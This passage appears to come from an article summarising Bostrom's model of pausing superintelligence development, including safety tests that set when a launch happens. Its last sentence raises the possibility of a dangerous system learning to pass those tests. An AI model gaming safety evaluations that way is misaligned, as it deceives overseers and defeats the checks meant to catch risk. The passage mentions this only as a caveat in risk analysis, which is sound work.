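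That limit would be much less strict if humanity could flourish without superintelligence, or if later generations could reverse the ban. Because extinction is irreversible, a pause that is hard to end is a smaller danger than a launch of superintelligence that goes wrong, if the two are about equally likely.

One way to keep a pause from becoming permanent is to decide beforehand what evidence would end it. Bostrom models a series of safety tests, each of which a system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk. Developers launch sooner when the system keeps passing and later when it keeps failing. In a version of the five-year scenario where the starting risk is unknown, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and reduce the average risk at launch from 20 per cent to 17. In another scenario, they shorten the pause by about two years but slightly raise the risk. The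 benefit depends on tests that a dangerous system could not learn to pass, and on developers who would hold back a profitable product that failed.
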